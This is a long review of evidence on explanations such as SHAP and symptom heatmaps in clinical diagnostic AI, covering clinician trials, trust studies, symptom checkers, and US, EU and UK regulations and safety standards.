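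The physicians noticed something was wrong with the unsafe advice. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real increase, but one would expect a clearer one if doctors used explanations to check suspicious advice.

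Feature importance also attracted the least attention of the four explanations relative to its size on the screen, 3.3 times what random looking would produce. An explanation based on training examples attracted 6.1 times the random level, but the physicians rated it the least useful. None of the four showed a correlation between its usefulness rating and how often physicians looked at it. Because all four appeared together, the experiment can't show what effect each would have had alone.

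The doses suggest that the physicians resisted some unsafe advice. Their final dose of the blood-pressure drug differed from unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from safe ones by 0.04. Their final fluid dose differed from unsafe and safe recommendations by about the same amount, 155 and 171 millilitres per hour respectively. These differences depend on how extreme the researchers made the advice, so they don't directly measure how far the physicians moved towards it. The study also had no group without explanations.

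*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked ten clinicians to evaluate SHAP and two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs to be in hospital. In what appears to be the same study, Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians followed 86% of the model's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. The rate was similar for all the explanation formats. Such high compliance is a warning sign, but the study doesn't show that the explanations caused it, since the clinicians might have followed the predictions just as often without them.

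*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used a control that would help here. The researchers shuffled the contributions among the features in the explanations for a model's insulin doses, so that the score for a blood test might appear next to the patient's age. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be medically plausible. Doctors then saw the model's dose with the false explanation, without being told it was false. If doctors do as well with shuffled scores as with real ones, the content of the explanation can't be what helps them. The researchers tried this in only ten cases and scored a mixture of dose accuracy and confidence, so their experiment is more useful as a design for larger trials than as evidence about diagnosis.

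*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a symptom heatmap. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 cases of suspicious lung lesions from the history, symptoms, laboratory results and imaging findings. A conversational AI suggested a diagnosis and explained it with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the suggestions were wrong. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but highlighted text received the highest trust ratings, although the researchers had predicted the lowest.

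The task was too easy to reveal much about accuracy. The practitioners chose from three options and were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They made only about 31 errors in 880 decisions, divided among four formats. All four formats were explanations, so the experiment can't show whether any of them was better than no explanation.

The best starting point for a trial of symptom heatmaps may be a Japanese experiment that used no explanations. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 written cases, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the physicians also received an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses. According to *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a further analysis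 of the same trial, the cases contained only the patient's history and vital signs, and the list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of them. A heatmap trial could add a third group that receives the same list with the symptoms coloured for each diagnosis. It would need many more participants, since Jabbour and colleagues had over 220 clinicians in each group and their interval for the effect they most wanted to measure was still ten points wide.

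### Why the share of positive studies is misleading

Reviews report more favourable results than the stronger trials. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six mixed results, four no effect and one a negative effect.

The 68% share of positive studies probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because the review accepted studies that compared explained AI with no AI, as well as those that compared it with AI predictions alone. It counts the neurosurgeons' full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although the prediction alone produced 5.2 of those six points. Counting positive studies also gives a study of four clinicians the same weight as a study of a hundred. About 65% of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the review rated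 about 60% as having a high risk of bias. The largest study in the review had 118 participants, so the review can't have included the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which had 457.

Three of the eight studies with a low risk of bias are less encouraging. In one, the heatmap added no significant benefit for the neurosurgeons. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest AI display. In the third, 45 emergency physicians who used a tool with heatmaps in their daily work to read chest X-rays for COVID-19 did not change their diagnoses. The tool's predictions had no effect either, so this result is weak evidence about the heatmap in particular.

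Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduce automation bias. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of the main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Errors in an attribution method can't explain this failure because the explanations were handmade, so better SHAP values would not necessarily have helped.

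Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of all kinds of clinical AI and found positive results in about 86%. They warn against reading this as an estimate of effectiveness, since the outcomes ranged from accuracy to user acceptance. Fifty-three studies included explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy, and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats increasing mental effort or over-reliance. Some studies must have reported both, since the two counts total more than 53.

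Some good evidence favours explanations. Strong and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who didn't. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy rose for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The overall average doesn't show whether the explanations helped when the AI was wrong.

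*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), an earlier study of this kind of explanation, found no improvement in accuracy among 116 clinicians, but their confidence and trust increased. These explanations go further than an ordinary heatmap by locating features that dermatologists already use to recognise melanoma. Together, the two studies suggest at most a small benefit.

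The two studies in which Ud Din and colleagues found reduced automation bias both gave clinicians something to compare. One showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 readers similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both samples are small, but the approach would be easy to try with symptoms. A tool could display the heatmaps for the two leading diagnoses side by side. For the man with chest pain, "worse on breathing in" would be blue under angina and red under pulmonary embolism, drawing the doctor's attention to the symptom that best distinguishes the two diagnoses.

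## Trust ratings, interviews and tools in use

Asking clinicians whether they trust a display is much quicker than testing how well they diagnose with it. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten studies in which practising clinicians rated or described their trust in AI that came with explanations. Explanations increased trust in five of these studies. Two found that explanations could raise or lower it, two found no effect, and one reached no conclusion.

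Counting the positive studies overstates the strength of their evidence. In the largest, 295 doctors at three Taiwanese hospitals answered a questionnaire, and those who found AI results easier to understand were more inclined to trust them. Both measures are opinions, and doctors who like AI may well give high ratings on both. The positive study whose method was closest to a symptom heatmap used SHAP to explain predictions of antibiotic resistance in intensive care, but it did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

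Even a well-measured rise in trust would not show that a tool deserves it. In one of the studies with mixed results, 41 doctors and pharmacists working on chemotherapy prescriptions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Another study used the confidence of 13 radiologists reading knee images as a proxy for trust, and found no association between their confidence and accuracy.

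Trust ratings are evidence that a display is reliable only if they fall when the display is wrong. Researchers could check this by giving some clinicians shuffled scores, as in the insulin experiment, or by pairing the same design with a less accurate model. If the ratings stayed the same, they would mostly reflect how the display looks. None of the ten studies tried to determine how much trust would be appropriate.

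Trust ratings are more useful for predicting whether clinicians will use a tool. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that distrust of correct advice also harms accuracy, so the developer of a good tool has a legitimate reason to want higher ratings, but must first show by other means that the tool is good.

### Thirty-one evaluations and no negative verdict

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 more recent studies, published after 2017 in leading journals and conferences, in which clinicians and other users evaluated explanations in clinical decision support. Sixteen studies used questionnaires, five asked participants to think aloud while they worked, four used interviews, one used a focus group and five combined methods. SHAP was the most common explanation method, used in 12 studies. The studies had between 3 and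 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had at least 30.

According to the survey's abstract, over 80% of studies used post hoc, model-agnostic methods. In its table, 28 of the 31 studies explained the model after training, but only 20 (65%) used a method that works on any model. The difference matters to a hospital that can't access its tool's internals, because it needs a method that works without them.

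Gambetti and colleagues classify participants' perceptions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. For SHAP, they list eight positive and four neutral studies. The lack of negative ratings offers limited reassurance, because participants can view explanations favourably even when the explanations don't help them. The melanoma study in which clinicians gained trust but not accuracy counts as positive. A neurology study counts as neutral, although its participants did worse when they found the explanations clearer. Many of the researchers also asked about a tool they had built themselves, which probably makes participants more polite.

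In a study on diabetes risk, practitioners found SHAP charts informative but too complex, and preferred simple bar charts that compared the patient with others. In a study of X-rays, 12 radiographers preferred a plain yes-or-no answer over a heatmap, and the heatmaps often led them to disagree with the AI. Users of a sleep-medicine tool found its explanations useful for confirming predictions but less helpful in ambiguous cases, where doctors need the most help.

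A sepsis study asked doctors to rank the key features before they saw LIME's ranking. This avoided a common weakness, because the doctors could not adjust their views to fit the chart. LIME's ranking matched theirs on at least two features in 69% of cases, and 78% of the doctors were satisfied. The comparison still measures plausibility, but more carefully than asking doctors whether a chart they have already seen makes sense.

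Some favourable evidence also goes beyond opinion. In a study of image heatmaps, radiologists learned false lessons from a poorly performing AI system, but explanations reduced this effect.

Another sepsis study suggests that "trust" is too crude a term for how clinicians use AI recommendations. Researchers watched 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while using a treatment recommender with SHAP explanations, and identified four patterns: ignore, negotiate, consider and rely. Clinicians who negotiated weighed the parts of a recommendation separately and relied on only some of them. Neither a single rating from 1 to 5 nor a record of whether the clinician accepted the recommendation would show this partial reliance.

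### What clinicians say in interviews

Interviews can help explain the ratings. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, from fields including general practice, oncology, radiology and surgery, for about half an hour each. They showed the clinicians importance scores, simple rules and counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would alter a prediction. The clinicians tended to prefer the scores because they could take them in at a glance, but this simplicity made some of them suspicious. One asked, "is it really then that simple?", and another found such scores "not believable" for complex decisions.

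Only two people are quoted on this point, but their suspicion is reasonable because a bar chart cannot show a rule like "A or B", and a real diagnostic model may contain many such rules. Clinicians who find the chart too simple may therefore understand its limits better than those who find it clear.

Three of the eight clinicians who discussed trust said they would automatically trust a device once it had been tested, certified and approved, as they do laboratory equipment. For them, the checks made during approval may matter more than the explanation on the screen. Another clinician separated trust from responsibility and wondered how a doctor could feel comfortable answering for a decision that was not her own.

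*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. They saw a desktop prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three main factors behind each warning. For each of two patients, they compared the factors from two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method ranked first the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the other left it out. For the second, both methods included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

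The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was correct. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one nurse would "probably always take that seriously" even if the explanation was poor. They also judged explanations by how plausible they seemed, and one senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth".

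However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so a bad explanation could do little harm. If an alert is wrong, a clinician may need the explanation to find out, and one that lists the wrong factors could lead her to check the wrong thing. The interviews do not show how tolerant clinicians would be of bad explanations when the alert is also wrong.

Rahman concludes that explanations matter most when clinicians are deciding whether to trust a new tool, and less as they become familiar with it. This is plausible, since 11 of the 14 participants linked trust to repeated exposure, consistent performance and the results they saw in patients. But the researchers interviewed each person once, and the decision support that 11 participants had used was not driven by AI, so participants were predicting their own behaviour. To observe the change, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians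 for months.

If Rahman is right, clinicians will give the least attention to a heatmap after a long period of good performance. They would then be unlikely to notice from the colours that a software update had changed what the model relies on.

The display closest to a symptom heatmap is in Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. The model uses symptom questionnaires and background information to predict which of four treatments a patient needs: for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. One panel ranks the features that support the selected prediction, and another ranks those against it. Five of the nine psychologists on the screening team of a Danish online clinic tried the tool on invented patients.

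The psychologists said that evidence for and against a prediction matched the way they reason. They also valued a separate plot of the model's uncertainty. But they would trust the tool only in low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards, such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted ongoing data on its performance.

The model matches their reasoning partly because the developers trained it on treatments that psychologists at the same clinic had chosen. Even with this match, some features may not be clinical evidence. In the paper's example, one of the three strongest reasons for predicting depression is that the patient did not know which treatment to apply for. That answer may help predict the clinic's decisions, but a psychologist could reasonably object to letting it influence treatment.

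### Patients and symptom checkers

Most studies of symptom checkers involve patients and the general public, not clinicians. Lay people usually can't judge whether a highlighted symptom fits a disease, so the results are weak evidence of how a doctor would respond.

In one online experiment, 750 healthy UK residents watched a three-minute video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that needs urgent treatment. Each participant saw one of four versions of the explanation:

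| Type | Migraine | Temporal arteritis |
|---|---|---|
| Influential symptoms | Slow-onset headache and nausea | Severe pain at the temples, painful scalp and jaw |
| Similar cases | 8,217 people with these symptoms had migraine | 8,217 people with these symptoms had temporal arteritis |
| Counterfactual | Without nausea, the suggestion would be tension headache | Without scalp and jaw pain, the suggestion would be migraine |
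| None | No reason given | No reason given |

The type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust in the migraine diagnosis (P = 0.65). For temporal arteritis, the difference was larger but still not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The disease mattered more, as responses differed significantly between the two diagnoses in three of the four versions, including the one without an explanation. The researchers suggest that people compare a familiar disease with what they already know and have little need for an explanation.

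The influential-symptoms version puts into words what a symptom heatmap shows, and the researchers had seen similar explanations in commercial symptom checkers. In the experiment, though, a medical adviser chose the symptoms, and the chatbot was scripted. No diagnostic model produced the explanation, so participants' trust in it cannot be evidence that such explanations faithfully reflect how a model reaches its diagnosis.

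Of the 195 participants who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease. A list of symptoms that support one diagnosis does not address this fear, but it might help if the display also showed why the tool ranked the more serious diseases lower.

Tsai, You and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers*, interviewed 25 users of existing checkers about the explanations they needed. They then designed a COVID-19 checker with three types of explanation and tested it with 20 people in a laboratory. The explanations significantly improved several aspects of the user experience. In a Penn State press release, *explanations online symptom checkers could improve user trust*, one of the researchers says the study "proves" that suitable explanations can help users make informed decisions. To prove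 that, the researchers would need to show that people who saw explanations chose the right care more often, not only that they had a better experience.

### Records that would show how clinicians use a heatmap

Tests with prototypes and invented patients cannot show what happens on a busy ward. The Dutch clinicians could not describe it from experience either, because they all said there was very little AI decision support in their work.

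In a think-aloud study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, the 16 doctors and pharmacists made two kinds of mistake with explanations of AI advice on cancer prescriptions. Some skipped the explanations because they were not interested, found them too complex or redundant, or did not want the delay. Others misunderstood the explanations or read them only to confirm their first judgement.

It should be easy to measure how often clinicians skip the heatmap if they have to click to open it. The tool's log could record each opening, the selected diagnosis and how long the display stayed open. Researchers could also test Rahman's conclusion by breaking down the opening rate by months of experience with the tool. If the heatmap is always on the screen, researchers can't tell from the log whether anyone looked at it and would need eye tracking or direct observation.

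To find out what clinicians do next, a hospital would have to link the log to the patient's record, including the doctor's diagnosis before and after opening the heatmap, any new tests and the confirmed diagnosis. If doctors accepted 80% of suggestions when they opened the heatmap and 60% when they didn't, the colours might have persuaded them, or they might mostly open the heatmap when they already agree and want a reason to write in the notes. Hiding the heatmap in a random sample of cases would distinguish between these explanations, and the confirmed diagnoses would show whether any extra acceptance was justified.

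Tracing an incident to a misleading display is harder. An incident report may describe a missed lung clot without mentioning that "pain on exertion" was red under angina. The hospital may also be unable to recreate the screen later, because an update can change the colours. The tool would have to store the heatmap as the clinician saw it, along with the patient's answers, the model version, the attribution method and the baseline. Investigators could then check whether the colours misrepresented how the model reached its output or accurately showed a bad reason that the clinician accepted. Without such a record, a hospital could have no reported incidents simply because nobody could connect an error to the display.

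## What regulators and standards ask of explanations

In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose patients can stay outside medical device regulation if, among other things, doctors can review the basis for its suggestions. From August 2028, the European Union will require most developers of such software to make its output interpretable. Neither rule requires developers to show that the software's explanations are faithful. Other texts call for indirect evidence about faithfulness, but several are voluntary.

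### The four American criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion, which is binding law, and makes nonbinding recommendations. FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that FDA calls the software covered by the exclusion "non-device" decision support and the software it regulates "device" decision support.

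To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
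4. It enables those professionals to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they make decisions about a patient.

A list of symptoms easily passes the first two criteria. FDA counts a single laboratory result as medical information, so the seven blood values in Haas and colleagues' heart failure prototype would probably pass too. A heart tracing would fail, as would a file of genetic variants, which FDA treats as a pattern. A program for rare diseases could therefore meet the first criterion when it analyzes only symptoms but fail it when it also analyzes the patient's genome, even if the heatmap looked the same.

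Under the third criterion, FDA accepts a ranked list of options but not a specific diagnostic "output or directive". In one of its examples, which closely matches the tools that display symptom heatmaps, software gives a professional a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The software may present several diagnoses, or a single one when the alternatives are highly improbable, and the professional reviews, revises and finalises the result. When only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. If the software established a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms, FDA would regulate it as a device.

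A program that ranks angina first for the man with chest pain but keeps pulmonary embolism on the list fits this example. A program that shows only angina probably doesn't, because pulmonary embolism is not "highly improbable" when the pain gets worse on breathing in. Either program would still have to meet the fourth criterion.

### What it takes to review the basis

FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended purpose, users and patients, and identify the inputs, how to obtain them and what quality the data need. It should also explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should contain relevant information about the patient and note any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even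 if it is proprietary. FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA bases this position on automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act urgently. For example, software that predicts future cardiovascular events can qualify for the lenient treatment, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. By the same logic, the intensive-care alerts that Rahman showed to clinicians, which predict events up to eight hours ahead, would be devices in the United States, however good their explanations were.

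Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without settling which decisions are time-critical. A chest pain tool would very likely fail the fourth criterion in an emergency department, but the same model and heatmap might pass in a clinic that sees people with months of stable pain.

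FDA also says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such testing can show whether doctors find the explanation, understand it and have time to use it, but not whether the explanation is faithful, since a doctor can correctly read a colour that misrepresents the model. A heatmap with shuffled scores could therefore pass a usability test if it were easy to read.

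### A tool whose only stated basis is a heatmap

Suppose a developer offers a ranked list of diagnoses from a neural network, a symptom heatmap for each one, and no other account of how the tool works. Set against FDA's recommendations, the heatmap supplies little:

| FDA recommends | A heatmap alone supplies |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Nothing |
| Inputs, how to obtain them, data quality | The names of the inputs |
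| Method, development data, validation results | Nothing |
| Patient-specific information, including missing values | The patient's findings, but a grey symptom may be unasked, irrelevant or unexplained |

The tool would very probably fail the fourth criterion as FDA interprets it. The developer could best reply that FDA permits other approaches if they enable independent review, and that FDA says professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. A heatmap seems to offer that understanding, but a doctor can check only whether its colours are plausible.

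LIRICAL would have a stronger case, because a doctor could look up the frequencies behind each bar and check its length. FDA's own example has a similar advantage, because the software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease based on practice guidelines, which the doctor has the time and training to understand. A neural network trained on patient records has no guideline behind it, so the doctor has to rely much more on the description of its data and validation.

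The law can reasonably be read as already requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. The statute refers to the basis for the software's recommendations, and a doctor who reviews symptoms that did not drive the output is not reviewing that basis. FDA has not said this explicitly, and its guidance includes no test of whether an explanation matches the model. One objection is that a doctor can review a suggestion by comparing the patient's findings with a textbook, whatever the model did. This holds when the developer supplies the textbook evidence, but not when the developer presents the heatmap as the basis.

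A tool that fails the fourth criterion counts as a device, and FDA may require the developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. Developers generally decide for themselves whether their software qualifies for the exclusion, so an untested heatmap could be part of the reason nobody outside the company has examined the model.

The exclusion covers only software for health care professionals, so no explanation can exempt software intended for patients or caregivers. A symptom checker that shows the same heatmap in its doctor and patient versions could be a device only in the patient version. Under other policies, the FDA does not currently enforce the device requirements for some lower-risk products, but a clear explanation does not qualify a product for this treatment.

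### Shared principles for software that is a device

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint, non-binding transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The principles recommend that developers tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, as well as its logic "when available", and design this information around the people who need it.

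Because the principles ask for the model's logic only "when available", a developer with no reliable account of it can leave it out, report performance instead, and still follow them. That seems better than adding an attribution method of unknown quality just to have something to show. The principles give no way to test whether an explanation is faithful, so a developer who includes one has to find a test elsewhere.

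### The American disclosure rule that is about to end

A separate US rule covers health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and hospitals and doctors need certified ones to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. The rule's disclosure duty for predictive tools began at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, and applies to developers who supply such tools as part of certified health IT, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). These developers must provide "source attributes", often called a model card. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* describes the model card as a way for health care organisations to see how others developed, trained and validated an AI tool.

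On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes this duty. The rule also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The old requirements remain formally in force until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026.

The source attributes describe a model as a whole and never required an explanation for an individual patient, let alone a faithful one. The risk-management duty came slightly closer because it required developers to analyse risks related to intelligibility, among other characteristics. They could meet that duty by considering whether users would understand the output, without testing whether the explanation matched the model.

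ONC acted partly on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is believable, but a hospital's purchasing or safety team is more likely to read a description of training data than a doctor seeing a patient. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was. Once the change takes effect, hospitals will have to obtain such information through their contracts, so Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises health care providers to review their agreements.

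FDA's guidance partly fills the gap by recommending that developers disclose much of the same information if they want to keep their software outside device regulation. However, this is only a recommendation, whereas disclosure under the ONC rule was a condition of certification.

### The European Union after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act is binding on anyone who places AI systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also places duties on deployers, such as hospitals that use the systems. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is itself a medical device if device law requires an independent body to assess it. Most diagnostic software falls into that group.

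Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe, where applicable, the system's ability to give information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to interpreting the output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

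None of these articles requires a heatmap or sets a test for one, but Article 13 does require the instructions to be correct. If they state that the diagnosis depends on the symptoms marked in red, the provider arguably needs evidence for this, such as a deletion test. A legend that made a weaker claim would need less evidence. It is unknown how strictly authorities will interpret "correct", because they have not yet had to apply it to medical devices.

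European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency, the date is 2 December 2027. The developer of a medical device that also sorts emergency patients should plan for the earlier date. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Until the high-risk rules apply, developers must still comply with device law.

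A tool already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Other units of the same type and model can also stay on sale. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the European Parliament and Council set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an untested heatmap well into the 2030s without anyone breaching the Act. It is unclear whether replacing only the attribution method would count as a significant change, although it could change how the heatmap colours every patient's symptoms.

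Two further changes could narrow the duties. The amendments let the European Commission limit an AI Act requirement where device law already gives equivalent protection, and Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) says the Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. Device law has no close equivalent of the rule on automation bias, so that duty seems fairly unlikely to be limited this way. Mondaq also reports a separate proposal from December 2025 that would move some software into lower risk classes. If a diagnostic tool moved to a class that needs no independent assessment, the AI Act would no longer treat it as high-risk on that ground.

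Technical standards could eventually define what counts as interpretable output. Systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain significant decisions, but only when the AI system involved is listed in Annex III. Ordinary diagnostic devices are not on that list, so patients whose doctors use them have no such right under the Act. Even where the right applies, it covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a hospital could explain without giving a score for each symptom.

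### Safety standards and what they expect of a safeguard

The standards for health software and medical devices deal with harm in general, and they apply to explanations without singling them out.

In the National Health Service (NHS) in England, DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy it. Both are mandatory information standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. In practice, NHS buyers also make DCB0129 a condition of their contracts. The 2018 versions require a hazard log, a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for its stated use. A hospital buying a tool should check with NHS England whether a newer version applies.

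Neither standard mentions faithfulness. But a convincing heatmap could lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, and both the manufacturer and the hospital would have to assess that hazard. The hospital can observe how its doctors use the heatmap, but the manufacturer will have to do many tests of the underlying model.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, comes closest to requiring proof. It is voluntary, but regulators in the United States and the EU recognise it, so most device manufacturers follow it. Under the standard, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and introduce measures to control the risk. They must then verify that each measure is effective and check whether it creates new risks. The standard also ranks warnings and other information for users below safer design and built-in protection.

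If a manufacturer's risk file lists the heatmap as a safeguard against wrong suggestions, the manufacturer needs evidence that it works as one. A trial that includes wrong suggestions could provide this evidence, unlike a deletion test, but the trials so far give little reason to expect success. A manufacturer that doesn't claim the heatmap as a safeguard wouldn't need this evidence, but would still have to consider the harm the heatmap might do, including through foreseeable misuse such as basing drug doses on the colours.

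The British Standards Institution's 2023 standard, BS 30440, is voluntary and specific to AI in health care. Developers can have an auditor assess a product against it, and a hospital can ask for the result before buying. The institution's public description of the standard covers clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work, ethics and fair outcomes, but includes no test of whether explanations are faithful. A hospital that receives a certificate should therefore ask separately what evidence supports the heatmap.

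| Text | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds | What it asks about explanations | Proof of faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act exclusion and FDA guidance | Law in force; guidance not binding | Developers who want to avoid device regulation | Professionals can review the basis independently | Not stated; arguably implied |
| US, Canadian and UK principles | Not binding | Nobody | Communicate the logic when available | No |
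| US source-attribute rule | Ends 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified health IT | Describe the model's development and validation | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules apply to devices from 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers | Interpretable output, correct instructions, awareness of automation bias | Not stated; depends on what the instructions claim |
| DCB0129 | Mandatory for the NHS in England | Manufacturers | Nothing specific; assess hazards | No |
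| DCB0160 | Mandatory for the NHS in England | Deploying organisations | Nothing specific; assess hazards | No |
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary, widely followed | Manufacturers who claim to follow it | Nothing specific; verify that safeguards work | No, but proof of effectiveness if the heatmap is a safeguard |
| BS 30440 | Voluntary | Developers who claim to meet it | Validate the product as a whole | None in the public description |

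## How to argue that a symptom heatmap is safe to rely on

The NHS standards require both the manufacturer and the hospital to produce a safety case, but don't specify what evidence about a heatmap it should include. Jia and colleagues published a partial safety case that uses explanations as evidence. Their model predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. Its inputs are mostly measurements and ventilator settings, not symptoms, but the importance scores work the same way.

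### A safety case for a ventilator model

Doctors who remove a breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. Jia and colleagues trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV hospital records, to predict from 25 features whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed within the next hour. Their one safety requirement was that the prediction be timely.

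They wrote the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. The diagram also marks the claims that need more work:

| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The training data are suitable | None in this study | Undeveloped |
| The choice of model balances accuracy and explainability | Comparison of six types of model | Supported |
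| Training reflects the safety requirement | Training patients who most influenced one prediction | Partly supported |
| The software is built correctly | None in this study | Undeveloped |
| The model performs well | The same comparison of models | Supported |
| The model is robust | Altered versions of one patient's record | Needs more patients |
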